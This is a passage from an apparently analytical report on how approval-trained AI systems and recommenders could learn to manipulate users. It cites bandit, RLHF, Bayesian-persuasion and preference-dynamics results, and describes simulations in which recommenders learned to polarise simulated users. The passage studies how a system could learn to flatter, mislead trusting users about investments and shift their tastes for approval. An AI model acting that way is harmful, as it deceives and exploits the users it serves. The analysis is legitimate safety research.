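Nobody tells the optimizer which group to look at, and searching has a cost. A tester who checks 1,000 candidate groups, and still wants only a 5% risk of any false alarm, has to divide that risk by 1,000. The threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.06, and the number of ratings per style within the group rises from 17 to about 51. With a million candidate groups it is about 84, or 4,200 overall, still roughly a ninth of the pooled figure. The cost grows with the logarithm of the number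 of groups because large chance deviations are so rare. (With samples this small the formula is only approximate.)

An optimizer may not even pay that much, because steering a group that likes both styles equally costs it no approval.

Recognising the group also makes steering worthwhile in some cases where steering everybody would lower approval. If the other 98% of users liked the steering style one point less than the frank one, steering everybody would lower overall approval by about 0.2 points, and an optimizer that treated all users alike would learn to be frank. An optimizer that could recognise the 2% would steer only them and raise overall approval by 0.8 points.

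### The pull of the starting model

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the model as it was before training on ratings. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the goal as

penalised value = average reward − (1/η) × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions of replies, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. If the reward is approval, the policy that maximises this value gives each reply a probability proportional to

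(its probability under the starting model) × exp(η × its approval)

An optimizer can learn the penalised optimum faster than it can learn which reply is best. Without a penalty, a small error in estimated approval can make the optimizer choose the wrong reply every time and lose the full difference in approval between that reply and the best one. With a penalty, the same error only shifts the probabilities slightly, and close to the optimum the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The error shrinks as 1/√n after n ratings, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. Getting within ε of the penalised optimum therefore takes on the order of η/ε ratings instead of 1/ε², and halving ε doubles the number of ratings instead of quadrupling it. Regret, the sum of these losses over T rounds, grows as log T with the penalty and as √T without it.

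Ji and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on penalised regret for K unrelated options. Regret grows as ηK log T or ηK(log T)² until η exceeds about √(T/K). Above that, it grows as √(KT), as it would with no penalty. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) reports the same change in simulations, where regret grew as log T at η = 0.01 and as √T at η = 1,000.

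Real training can fall in the slow regime. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained models on mathematics problems with a penalty weight of 0.001, which corresponds to η = 1,000, and used no penalty on one set of problems. With η = 1,000 and ten options, the fast regime starts at about ten million ratings by Ji and colleagues' threshold, ignoring constant factors.

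A penalty also reduces the need to experiment. Bandit algorithms normally try uncertain options on purpose, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimizer with a penalty can simply act on its current best estimates, still with regret of order log T and about 1/ε samples. This resembles what companies do when they retrain on whatever ratings come in. It works because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum never changes the probability of a reply by more than a factor of e^η, so the model keeps producing every kind of reply that it started with. However, the paper's online bound also contains a factor of e^η, so it guarantees little when the penalty is weak. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from a bound of this kind, but also finds that deliberate exploration helps once the penalty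 is weak enough.

All these results measure loss against the penalised target, which may have much lower approval than the best the optimizer could get. In the example of the 2%, suppose the starting model uses the steering style in 1% of its replies and η is 20. For an optimizer that can't tell users apart, the approval gap is 0.008. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of steering by e^(0.16), which raises its share from 1% to about 1.2%. An optimizer that has reached this target has no further penalised regret, but it gets about 7,900 fewer thumbs up per million rated replies than it would by always steering. Ji and colleagues warn that logarithmic penalised regret does not guarantee low regret in the ordinary sense.

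If the optimizer can recognise the susceptible users, the gap among them is 0.4, and the penalty multiplies the odds of steering them by e^8, or about 3,000. The target is now to steer those users in 97% of replies and everyone else in 1%. The penalty almost rules out steering when users look alike, but it hardly restrains steering of susceptible users once the optimizer can recognise them. Averaged over all users, the trained model would still look very close to the starting one. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a reply misleads anyone, so a starting model that often flatters its users can go on doing so without being penalised.

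Making the penalty very weak allows nearly full approval but loses the fast rate. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that the penalty has to shrink in proportion to ε to bring the penalised optimum within ε of the unpenalised one, and the number of samples then goes back to order 1/ε².

### One rating for a whole conversation

Users often rate a conversation only once, at the end. If a user exchanges ten messages with a chatbot about a friend's restaurant and then presses thumbs up, the optimizer has to determine which replies led to the rating. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem credit assignment.

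If one steering reply raises approval of the whole conversation by two points, the optimizer still needs about 6,000 rated conversations with that reply and 6,000 without it, but it gets one rating per conversation instead of a possible ten. If a user's final judgement is an average over ten replies, a reply that would raise approval by two points on its own raises it by only 0.2, and the optimizer needs about 620,000 conversations of each kind.

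*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that feedback on outcomes is not inherently harder to learn from than feedback on each step, provided that the data has good coverage, meaning roughly that it includes enough of the situations a better policy would reach. For learning from a fixed log, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that the penalty for using only outcome feedback is one extra factor of the number of steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent under a similar condition, but it also constructs two-step problems in which feedback on outcomes alone is exponentially worse.

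A single comparison between two whole conversations gives even less information, because it also doesn't show how much better one was. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) prove in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* that an optimizer can still approach the best policy with one such comparison per round. Its speed depends on how smoothly reward varies between similar situations. For very smooth problems, halving the average regret takes about four times as many comparisons. The guarantee weakens sharply for rougher problems, and at one moderate setting of the smoothness parameter, halving the regret takes about 4,000 times as many.

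κ also matters again when conversations are long. Differences in score add up over a conversation, so users can almost unanimously prefer one that is slightly better at every turn. If scores can differ by up to 1 at each turn, κ is about 150 for five turns and 22,000 for ten. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret bound for this kind of feedback that grows as √(κd³T). Their algorithm compares a conversation from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, much as a company tests a new model against the one it would replace. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, also get regret of order √T, for general function classes. They argue that pairing a new policy with an older one balances trying new behaviour against using what already works.

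Even an optimizer that knew the value of every reply would have to learn where each reply leads. In Liu's model, which has a KL penalty and known rewards, the number of samples this takes grows with the cube of the number of steps that matter. It grows this fast because a process can return to the same state many times and repeat the same estimation error. If the process never returns to a state with an uncertain outcome, the number of samples for a given problem grows only with the square. Conversations meet this condition because the transcript gets longer with every message. But the number of samples is also proportional to the number of combinations of situation and action, which is enormous for transcripts, so here too the optimizer has to generalise from one conversation to another.

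A system may be able to learn to steer users without identifying exactly which sentence earned a thumbs up. When a conversation scores above average, policy-gradient training, the standard family of methods for language models, raises the probability of everything the model wrote in it. If a gradual build-up over several replies earns the thumbs up, training can make the whole build-up more common.

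### Selecting a strategy the model already knows

A language model pretrained on sales manuals, love letters and political speeches can already write a persuasive message on request. The theory so far leaves this out and treats the optimizer as starting from nothing. If the model has the strategies it needs, ratings only have to select one of them. Choosing among K equally likely strategies takes log₂ K bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand strategies and 20 for a million.

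Twenty ratings would be enough to provide twenty bits if each gave a clear answer to a well-chosen question, but real ratings are far noisier. In the example with ten features, picking one style out of 1,024 took about 12,000 ratings, or 1,200 per bit. Even that figure depended on every rating giving information about all ten features at once. The number of ratings needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies, but it is many times larger than the logarithm itself.

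One argument about the limits of reinforcement learning seems to support the opposite conclusion. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) says that supervised training gives a model information with every token it has to predict, whereas policy-gradient training gives it only about one bit per episode (one complete attempt at a task). In one experiment, models attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The lab concluded that a LoRA adapter, a small add-on trained while the model's original weights stay fixed, could hold all the information from this training. Models with even the smallest adapters, of about 3 million parameters, learned as well as models whose weights were all trained. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts reinforcement learning with pretraining,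 and estimates that GPT-4 had about three bits of capacity for each token of text it was trained on.

Ratings may be enough to teach a model something as intricate as manipulation, even though each episode yields so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues that the few bits a reward provides all concern the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. The post notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps, and concludes that it works when the base model is already only a few bits away from the desired behaviour. The argument is explicitly speculative and assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. When the reward is users' approval, the bits all concern gaining approval, by whatever means the model does so.

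Morris and colleagues provide evidence that a few bits can be enough. They trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes) on top of a frozen language model with about 7 billion. Reinforcement learning raised its score on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Because 26 bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, the training must have drawn mainly on skills it already had. However, the training used about 90,000 yes-or-no rewards (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes), and these were accurate, unlike users' ratings.

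In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested the limits of such training by planting secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code belonging to a fictitious user. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only when its own answer matched, stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model made 1,536 guesses, and at most ten were right.

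On three-digit addition, however, which the model could mostly do already, reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 for supervised training at the same accuracy. A reward is only one bit, but it reinforces a whole answer, which can be as long and elaborate as the model can make it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the one-bit limit applies to answers the model rarely produces. The experiment used one small model and two artificial tasks, but the mechanism should hold more widely because a policy-gradient method cannot reward a reply the model never produces.

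For steering, then, the most important factor is how often the starting model already does it. A strategy that appears in one reply in a million takes 20 bits to specify, about three times the 6.6 bits for one that appears in one reply in a hundred, but it takes 10,000 times as many replies to detect. To detect a two-point advantage, the optimizer needs about 2,900 ratings of the rarer style, provided it has plenty of ratings of the usual one. If users rate 0.6% of replies, collecting those 2,900 ratings takes about 48 million replies when the strategy appears in 1% of them, and nearly 500 billion when it appears in one in a million.

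A system learns faster when strategies resemble each other, because ratings of mildly flattering replies are also evidence about extremely flattering ones. Retraining also speeds up learning. If each update cycle makes a strategy ten times as common, four cycles take it from one reply in a million to one in a hundred.

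## Models of users whose preferences and beliefs change

The counts so far are for users whose approval rates stay fixed while the optimizer learns them. If what a system shows people also changes what they like, the optimizer can win high approval while knowing very little about them, because their tastes move towards whatever it offers. Beliefs work differently, at least in theory, because a rational user takes into account the motives of whoever is informing her.

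### Liking that grows with repetition

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes a user by a list of numbers, one for each attribute an item can have. For films, the numbers might record how much she likes comedy or violence. Each item has a corresponding list. Both lists are unit vectors, so only their directions matter. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product of the two vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Affinity is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete dislike.

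Write p for the user's preferences and q for the item. After she consumes the item, her preferences become

p + η × (affinity for q) × q, rescaled to length 1

where the step size η measures how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her preferences move towards it, and if she dislikes it, they move away. The rule comes from earlier work on how political opinions polarise.

To see what repetition does, split p into a part along q and a part at right angles to it. Each time the system recommends the item, the first part grows by a factor of 1 + η and the second stays the same. If a is the affinity before a recommendation, then

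1/(new a)² − 1 = (1/a² − 1) / (1 + η)²

Suppose η is 0.1 and the user starts out barely interested, with an affinity of 0.1. The quantity 1/a² − 1 is then 99, and it has to fall to 0.235 for her affinity to reach 0.9. Each recommendation divides it by 1.21, so this takes 32 recommendations. (The closed formula that Dean and Morgenstern print for a fixed step size has half the exponent, which would double the number, but the recursion in their proof gives 32.)

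| Recommendations of the same item | 0 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.996 |

The first recommendation adds only 0.01, but the growth compounds, so a user who starts at 0.01 needs just 24 more recommendations than one who starts at 0.1. Impressionability matters more, since with a step size of 0.01, going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 300 recommendations.

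Affinity approaches its maximum so quickly that total regret, the shortfall from earning an affinity of 1 every time, stays below a constant however long the system runs. Total regret is about 18 in the example, and would be about 0.6 for an item that started at 0.9. Knowing the user's tastes well therefore reduces total regret by a fixed amount that doesn't grow with time. Dean and Morgenstern call the problem of maximising ratings nearly trivial in this setting.

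The system must determine whether the user's initial affinity is positive or negative. If the affinity starts at −0.1, the same 32 recommendations take it to −0.9. To find the sign, Dean and Morgenstern use two items that point in roughly opposite directions, one of which the user likes. The system picks one at random, recommends it for a number of rounds proportional to log T, and switches to the other if the ratings add up to less than zero. Its regret then grows only as log T. Starting with the wrong item does limited damage, because pushing the user away from an item she dislikes keeps her affinity for the opposing one positive.

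Their system observes the affinity directly, with some noise. Suppose instead that it gets only thumbs up or down, and that the chance of a thumbs up is (1 + affinity)/2, or 55% at an affinity of 0.1. If the user's tastes did not change, the system would need about 270 ratings to tell whether the affinity is positive or negative with 95% accuracy. Because her chance of giving a thumbs up rises above 80% while the system is testing, about 24 ratings are enough.

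Even 24 ratings is a lot to expect from one person. At the rate Nam and colleagues found among Google's developers, 32 recommendations produce an average of 0.2 ratings. In this model, a typical user's tastes have therefore largely shifted before she has rated anything. Exposure to the recommendations shifts her tastes, and ratings help the system choose the direction, which it could also guess from similar users.

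A system that always recommends the item with the highest predicted rating will produce the same drift, without planning it or representing the fact that tastes can change. Each user's preferences converge on the nearest available item, so a population with varied tastes ends up clustered around the items in the catalogue. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. Recommending one item to everybody instead attracts the people who mildly liked it and repels those who mildly disliked it.

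### Keeping preferences where they started

Dean and Morgenstern also consider a system that tries not to change its users. They replace the reward with the inner product of the user's current and initial preferences, which is 1 as long as her preferences haven't changed. Repeating a single item now fails, even if it is the closest one available, because any item that doesn't match her initial preferences perfectly pulls her away from them. Regret then grows in proportion to T.

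A random mixture of items can do much better. Suppose the user's tastes lie midway between two items, 30 degrees from each, so her affinity for both is 0.87. If the system recommends each item half the time, the pulls cancel on average and she stays near the middle. But if each item is 60 degrees away, the balance is unstable. Whichever item comes up more often at first becomes slightly more attractive and the other slightly less so, and the difference grows until her affinity is near 0.87 for one and −0.87 for the other. An even mixture of two items keeps her in place only if each is within 45 degrees of her tastes.

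With many items, the system has to choose the probabilities so that the direction of the strongest average pull (the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ over the recommended items) matches the user's original preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that regret then grows only as log T, provided that the user becomes less impressionable over time, the strongest pull clearly exceeds the next strongest, and no two items in the mixture pull against each other.

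The theorem's constants are also very large. If its unspecified constant is close to the stated ceiling of 175, the guarantee in the example with two items at 30 degrees covers only users whose step size starts at about one ten-millionth. Such users would hardly change, no matter what the system did. The result is better read as a description of how regret grows than as a guarantee for any real service.

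The system also has to know the user's initial preferences in full. Dean and Morgenstern show that exact ratings can in principle reveal them if the recommended items cover every attribute, even though each recommendation changes the user's preferences. They leave noisy ratings to future work. Maximising approval requires only the sign of one affinity, but leaving a user unchanged requires the direction of her whole preference vector. With 50 attributes, that means collecting ratings on at least 50 different items.

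Restraint also lowers approval. The balanced mixture of items at 30 degrees keeps affinity at 0.87 for as long as it runs, while repeating either item would soon raise it to nearly 1. An optimizer that started with the balanced mixture and was rewarded only for approval would learn to abandon the mixture.

### Menus and boredom

Most platforms offer several items and let the user pick. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) study a system that shows the user a menu of k out of n items in each round. She picks one with probability proportional to its score, which depends in an unknown way on her memory of past choices. The system's reward depends on what she picks.

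A menu limits steering, because the user can always choose something else. Suppose a platform has three videos, shows two at a time, and is trying to get a user to watch the first. If she likes all three equally and her preferences never change, she watches the first video half the time when it is in every menu. Now suppose she chooses between videos in proportion to their scores, and a video's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of everything she has watched. If the platform includes the first video in every menu and alternates the other two beside it, each time she watches the first video she becomes more likely to choose it again, and its share climbs to about 82%.

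Agarwal and Brown prove that a system can learn to steer users towards almost any mix of choices if their preferences grow roughly in proportion to familiarity and their memory is long but covers a shrinking fraction of their history. With other kinds of preferences, the system can reliably aim only at mixes that are available whatever the user has chosen before. When users weigh their whole history equally, its regret relative to those mixes grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Average regret then falls as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when regret grows as √T.

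They also find cases in which steering is hard. Computing how well the system could do beyond those always-available mixes is NP-hard in general, even with a complete description of the user's preferences. For users with very short memories and arbitrary smooth preferences, the regret of any algorithm grows faster than every polynomial in the number of items. A user who changes quickly and unpredictably is hard to exploit because what the system learned about her a few rounds ago no longer applies.

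In *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024) model the user's preferences as a state that the system controls through its recommendations, steering toward the state with the highest payoff. Their main condition is that the system can always move her preferences a short distance in any direction by choosing the right recommendation. Over T rounds, regret then grows as √T if her responses to recommendations are known, and as T^(3/4) if the system observes only its own payoffs.

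All these results favour an optimizer that repeats what works, but repetition can also put people off. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users quickly tire of recommendations that are too similar, along with work by Warlop and colleagues and by Leqi and colleagues on recommenders that account for this. In boredom models, showing an item lowers users' approval of it, and approval recovers while the system shows something else.

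Suppose 80% of users approve of one item when it is fresh and 70% approve of another. Approval of each item falls by three percentage points for every 10% of recent recommendations it makes up. Showing the first item every time lowers its approval to 50%. The best mixture shows it 58% of the time and gets about 60% approval overall. An optimizer facing such users therefore learns to vary its recommendations and gains nothing by narrowing their tastes.

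Short tests mislead in opposite directions under the two kinds of model. A quick trial on new users would find 80% approval for the first item, which gets only 50% if the system shows nothing else. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, with thumbs up at a rate of (1 + affinity)/2, a quick trial would find 55% approval for an item that reaches 95% after 32 repetitions. A company that tests on new users for a week would therefore overrate novelties and underrate content that people can be trained to like.

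Which model fits may depend on what is being repeated. A chatbot that ended every reply with the same compliment would probably annoy people within days, but one that found a new compliment each time might not. People would tire of the phrase while their taste for compliments grew. It takes field experiments to find out whether recommendations change people's preferences outside such models.

### Persuading someone who knows your motives

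Economists study changes in belief with a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In their opening example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and has to report the result truthfully.

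Without an investigation, the judge convicts no one, and an investigation that always uncovers the truth produces 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get 60 with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is exactly half, so the judge convicts. The judge knows how the investigation works and makes no mistake in reasoning.

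In general, an informed sender commits in advance to a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the best action given those beliefs. The sender can choose how much to reveal, but the receiver's beliefs must be right on average.

The same numbers work for the woman with the savings. Suppose 30% of new restaurants are sound investments, and a chatbot can tell which. It says "go ahead" for every sound restaurant and for a share x of the unsound ones. She knows the value of x, and invests if a "go ahead" makes the restaurant at least c likely to be sound. The largest x she will tolerate is

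x = (0.3/0.7) × (1 − c)/c

If c is 50%, this is 3/7, and she invests in 60% of cases. If she is warier and c is 75%, it is 1/7, and she invests in 40%.

A chatbot that doesn't know c can find the largest tolerable x by repeated halving. It first commits to x = 1/2. If she ignores its next "go ahead", the largest tolerable x is below 1/2, so it tries 1/4. If she follows the next "go ahead", it tries 3/8, and so on. Each response to a "go ahead" halves the range, so ten responses narrow it to 1/1,024. Only a "go ahead" tests her threshold, and she gets one in somewhat more than half of conversations, so ten responses take about 17 conversations when c is 50%.

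That is hundreds of times fewer than the ratings needed to detect a two-point gap in approval. The difference comes from assuming that she always reacts the same way to the same evidence, so each answer can supply a full bit. If she followed tolerable advice 90% of the time and intolerable advice 10% of the time, each answer would supply at most 0.53 bits, and ten bits would take at least 19 answers. At 60% and 40%, ten bits would take at least about 340 answers. If her willingness changed gradually with x instead of at a sharp threshold, the number of answers needed would again grow with the square of the precision.

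The method also needs one user with a stable threshold, or many users with the same one. If thresholds vary, a refusal may mean only that this user was warier than the last. The system then has to estimate what share of users would follow at each value of x, which takes as many ratings as estimating ordinary approval rates.

### What the system has to find out

Li and Lin (2024), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, turn the halving argument into a general theorem. In their model, users know the prior, meaning how common each state of the world is. The system knows what users want but has to learn the prior from their reactions. Its regret grows as log T with any number of possible reactions and as log log T with yes-or-no reactions, and no algorithm can improve on either rate.

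The rate is as slow as log log T because setting x too high does much more harm than setting it too low. The woman ignores the chatbot's advice altogether if x is slightly too high, whereas the chatbot loses only a few investments if x is slightly too low. *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (Feng, Tang and Xu, 2022) uses this difference to design a cautious search. In its simplest form, a system that has narrowed x to a range of width w starts at the bottom of the range and raises x in steps of w² until the user refuses. This narrows the range to a width of w², with one refusal and roughly one round's worth of missed opportunities.

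The cautious search needs four refusals to narrow the range from 1/2 to 1/65,536, whereas halving would take seven or eight on average. But the cautious search may need about 280 answers in total, compared with 15 for halving. It minimises lost payoff but learns more slowly, so the better method depends on whether the measure is regret or sample complexity, as in the two-arm bandit problem.

In Feng and colleagues' model, the platform doesn't know its users' preferences and sees only whether they watch or skip a recommended video. It still achieves log log T regret if it knows how users would rank the possible states of a video. If it doesn't, regret also depends on the number of states. One of their policies has regret that is exponential in that number and doubly logarithmic in T, and the other has regret that is polynomial in the number of states and in log T. However, the model assumes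 that all users have identical preferences and beliefs.

Learning is slower if users don't know the prior either. In Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, the system has to estimate it by counting, for example by recording how many restaurants turn out to be sound. Users' reactions don't help, because users have no private knowledge to reveal. Sampling error produces regret of order √(T log T), and Zu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than √T. With high probability, the system's recommendations must also be ones that users would be right to follow in every round. To ensure this, the system keeps a set of plausible priors and makes only recommendations that are worth following under all of them.

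In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) consider a system that knows neither the prior nor what users want. Its regret grows as √T, but with a multiplier that can be exponential in the number of states. They construct problems in which the system gains only if it induces one particular belief, which it must find among exponentially many candidates, and so prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Even when the system knows the prior, finding a nearly optimal rule can still take exponentially many rounds.

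This construction needs users to have two more possible actions than there are states. The main factor in Bacchiocchi and colleagues' upper bound is the number of ways to choose d items from d + n, where d is the number of states and n the number of actions. With 20 states, that number is about 500 billion for 22 actions but only 231 for two. The exponential barrier that seemed to protect users therefore disappears when their only options are to follow the advice or not, as with many requests to a chatbot.

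A second source of information is a more realistic defence. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies customers who also read a review site that the seller can't see. Whether a message persuades a customer depends on which review they read, so the seller has to repeat each message many times to estimate the share of customers who act on it, and then search for the points at which that share jumps. Each jump reveals one kind of review and how often customers see it.

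Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, even though the seller knows the prior and what customers want. They don't know whether a better algorithm exists. If none does, outside sources greatly slow the seller's learning. The average regret still goes to zero, though, and the seller ends up exploiting the reviews it has inferred. The analysis assumes that the review site never changes in response.

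| | What the system doesn't know | Growth of regret over T rounds | Rounds needed to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Lin | The prior, which users know | log log T for yes-or-no reactions, otherwise log T | About twice as many |
| Feng and colleagues | Users' preferences, apart from their ranking of the states | log log T | About twice as many |
| Zu and colleagues | The prior, which users don't know either | √(T log T) | Slightly more than four times as many |
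| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | The prior and users' preferences | √T, with a multiplier that can be exponential | About four times as many |
| Vurankaya and Topcu | Users' other sources | T^(3/4) | About 16 times as many |

Real services also deal with many kinds of people. In *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023), an adversary chooses which kind of user arrives in each round, and the system sees only what the user does. Regret still grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, which improves on an earlier bound of T^(4/5). But the system must know from the start every possible kind of user and what each kind wants.

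### Users who can be deceived

Every lower bound in the theory of persuasion depends on users who correctly discount what they hear. The woman with the savings tolerates a misleading "go ahead" three times in seven because she knows it happens that often and would stop listening if it happened more. If she instead believes the chatbot is honest, a "go ahead" convinces her completely, so the chatbot can say it about every restaurant and she will invest in all of them instead of 60%. The chatbot then has no threshold to find, so the lower bounds don't apply.

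The bounds therefore limit how quickly a system can learn to influence people who are already hard to fool, but not people who can be deceived. Learning may be easiest with the most trusting users, because a system doesn't need to tailor its message to someone who believes everything.

The other assumption that seldom holds is commitment, meaning that the sender announces its rule and sticks to it. No company tells users how often its chatbot wrongly reassures people, and the company itself may not know. Users could try to work out the rule from experience, but the system learns how the woman reacts to advice much faster than she learns how good the advice was. She finds out whether her restaurant was sound two years later, and by then the company has retrained the model many times.

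If users were fully rational, the lack of commitment would weaken the system. Users who knew that the chatbot aimed to get them to invest and could say anything would ignore a "go ahead", because it would carry little information. So a company's silence about how its model behaves helps the optimizer only if users trust the model more than its incentives warrant.

Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, relax part of the assumption of rationality. In their example, a company sells access to a language model and charges by the token (the unit of text that the model processes). The company can estimate whether the model will succeed at a task, and it earns more if the customer carries on regardless. The customer may be wrong about how often the model succeeds, but he knows the company's rule for advising him and uses Bayes' rule to interpret the advice. The company can learn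 his mistaken belief by repeatedly halving the range of possible beliefs, and its regret grows only as log² T.

The customer in this model may also realise that the company is learning from him, and act against his immediate interest to mislead it. For example, he might refuse good advice now so that the company becomes more forthcoming later. The algorithm in *Learning to Design Information* counters this by waiting a fixed number of rounds before it uses an answer. If he values each round at 90% of the one before, everything he could gain after a delay of 50 rounds is worth about 5% of a single round today, so he rarely benefits from pretending. The defence fails if he cares about the distant future as much as the present, though most people who press thumbs down presumably don't think that far ahead.

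Dean and Morgenstern's model has the opposite weakness, because liking always reinforces itself and nothing pulls users back towards their old tastes between recommendations. The first recommendation in the example raised affinity by only 0.01, so a pull of about that size from friends, habit or other media would stop the process at the start. The model also equates what people rate highly with what they want. Dean and Morgenstern name both points as directions for further work. The figure of 32 recommendations illustrates how quickly small effects can compound, but it can't serve as a forecast until someone measures how much each recommendation changes real users' tastes.

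An optimizer that could practise on simulated people might need even fewer reactions from real ones than these models suggest. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) analyses a seller who can ask a simulator of the customer a limited number of questions before sending a message. The paper mentions customer surveys, user studies and recent advances in AI as sources of such simulators, and gives an efficient method for choosing the questions. An accurate simulator could supply all of the ten answers that locate a customer's threshold, and the first message she received would already be close to the most persuasive one.

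## Experiments with simulated users

In mathematical models of steering, researchers assume a rule for how users respond and prove what an algorithm can achieve. In simulations, they run a real learning algorithm against a similar rule to see whether the algorithm learns to steer users and how soon. The early experiments used a recommender and simulated its users with a few lines of arithmetic. More recently, researchers have trained chatbots on the reactions of other language models playing the users.

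### Short-sighted learners

A recommender rewarded only for the next click seems to gain nothing from changing its users' tastes, because the benefit would come later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners trained only on immediate reward act only to increase immediate reward. In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Its training counts only the current round, so it should never cooperate. If it does, it is giving up immediate reward for later reward, as a recommender would to develop a taste in its users.

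Ordinary training almost always produced learners that didn't cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth. Large populations with frequent replacement often ended up cooperating. A learner that happens to cooperate scores better later, so the selection step can copy it even though its own training discourages cooperation.

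A company would do something similar if it trained each version of a chatbot on immediate ratings but kept whichever version had more users returning a month later. Choosing this way favors lasting effects on users even though the training doesn't. But with only a few versions to choose from, the selection would be much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' largest populations, which had 1,000 learners.

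Some learners cooperated without any selection. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards are higher. It therefore credited the current move with a benefit of the previous one. This happened only when the starting conditions favoured it, and otherwise the learner always ended up defecting.

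Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' interest in a type of article rose whenever the recommender put one at the top of the page, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw there. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the next click. In 20 trials, groups of 20 recommenders that underwent selection every ten steps became accurate sooner than groups without selection, and they changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, with one click per step.

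Selection increased these shifts among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly and reduced them among less accurate ones. A system may therefore have to become fairly good at its intended task before selection favours steering.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any investment it made. This largely worked in the game but not in the recommender simulation, probably because the copies diverged and needed different recommendations.

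### Learning to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, rewarded a recommender for clicks over a whole session, which gave it a direct incentive to steer users. Each simulated user receives 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each right-wing article she sees makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a ceiling of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research into how opposing views can polarise people on social media.

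Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the simulated user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1. In the experiment, the factor is random, with an average above 1. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while showing her seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. If the factor were 1.03 instead, the best plan that starts with right-wing articles would gain only about a tenth of a click. The benefit of polarising her therefore depends heavily on an effect that the experimenter chooses.

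The recommender, which used Q-learning, found the polarising plan. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what they clicked on. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with simulated users it had not been trained on.

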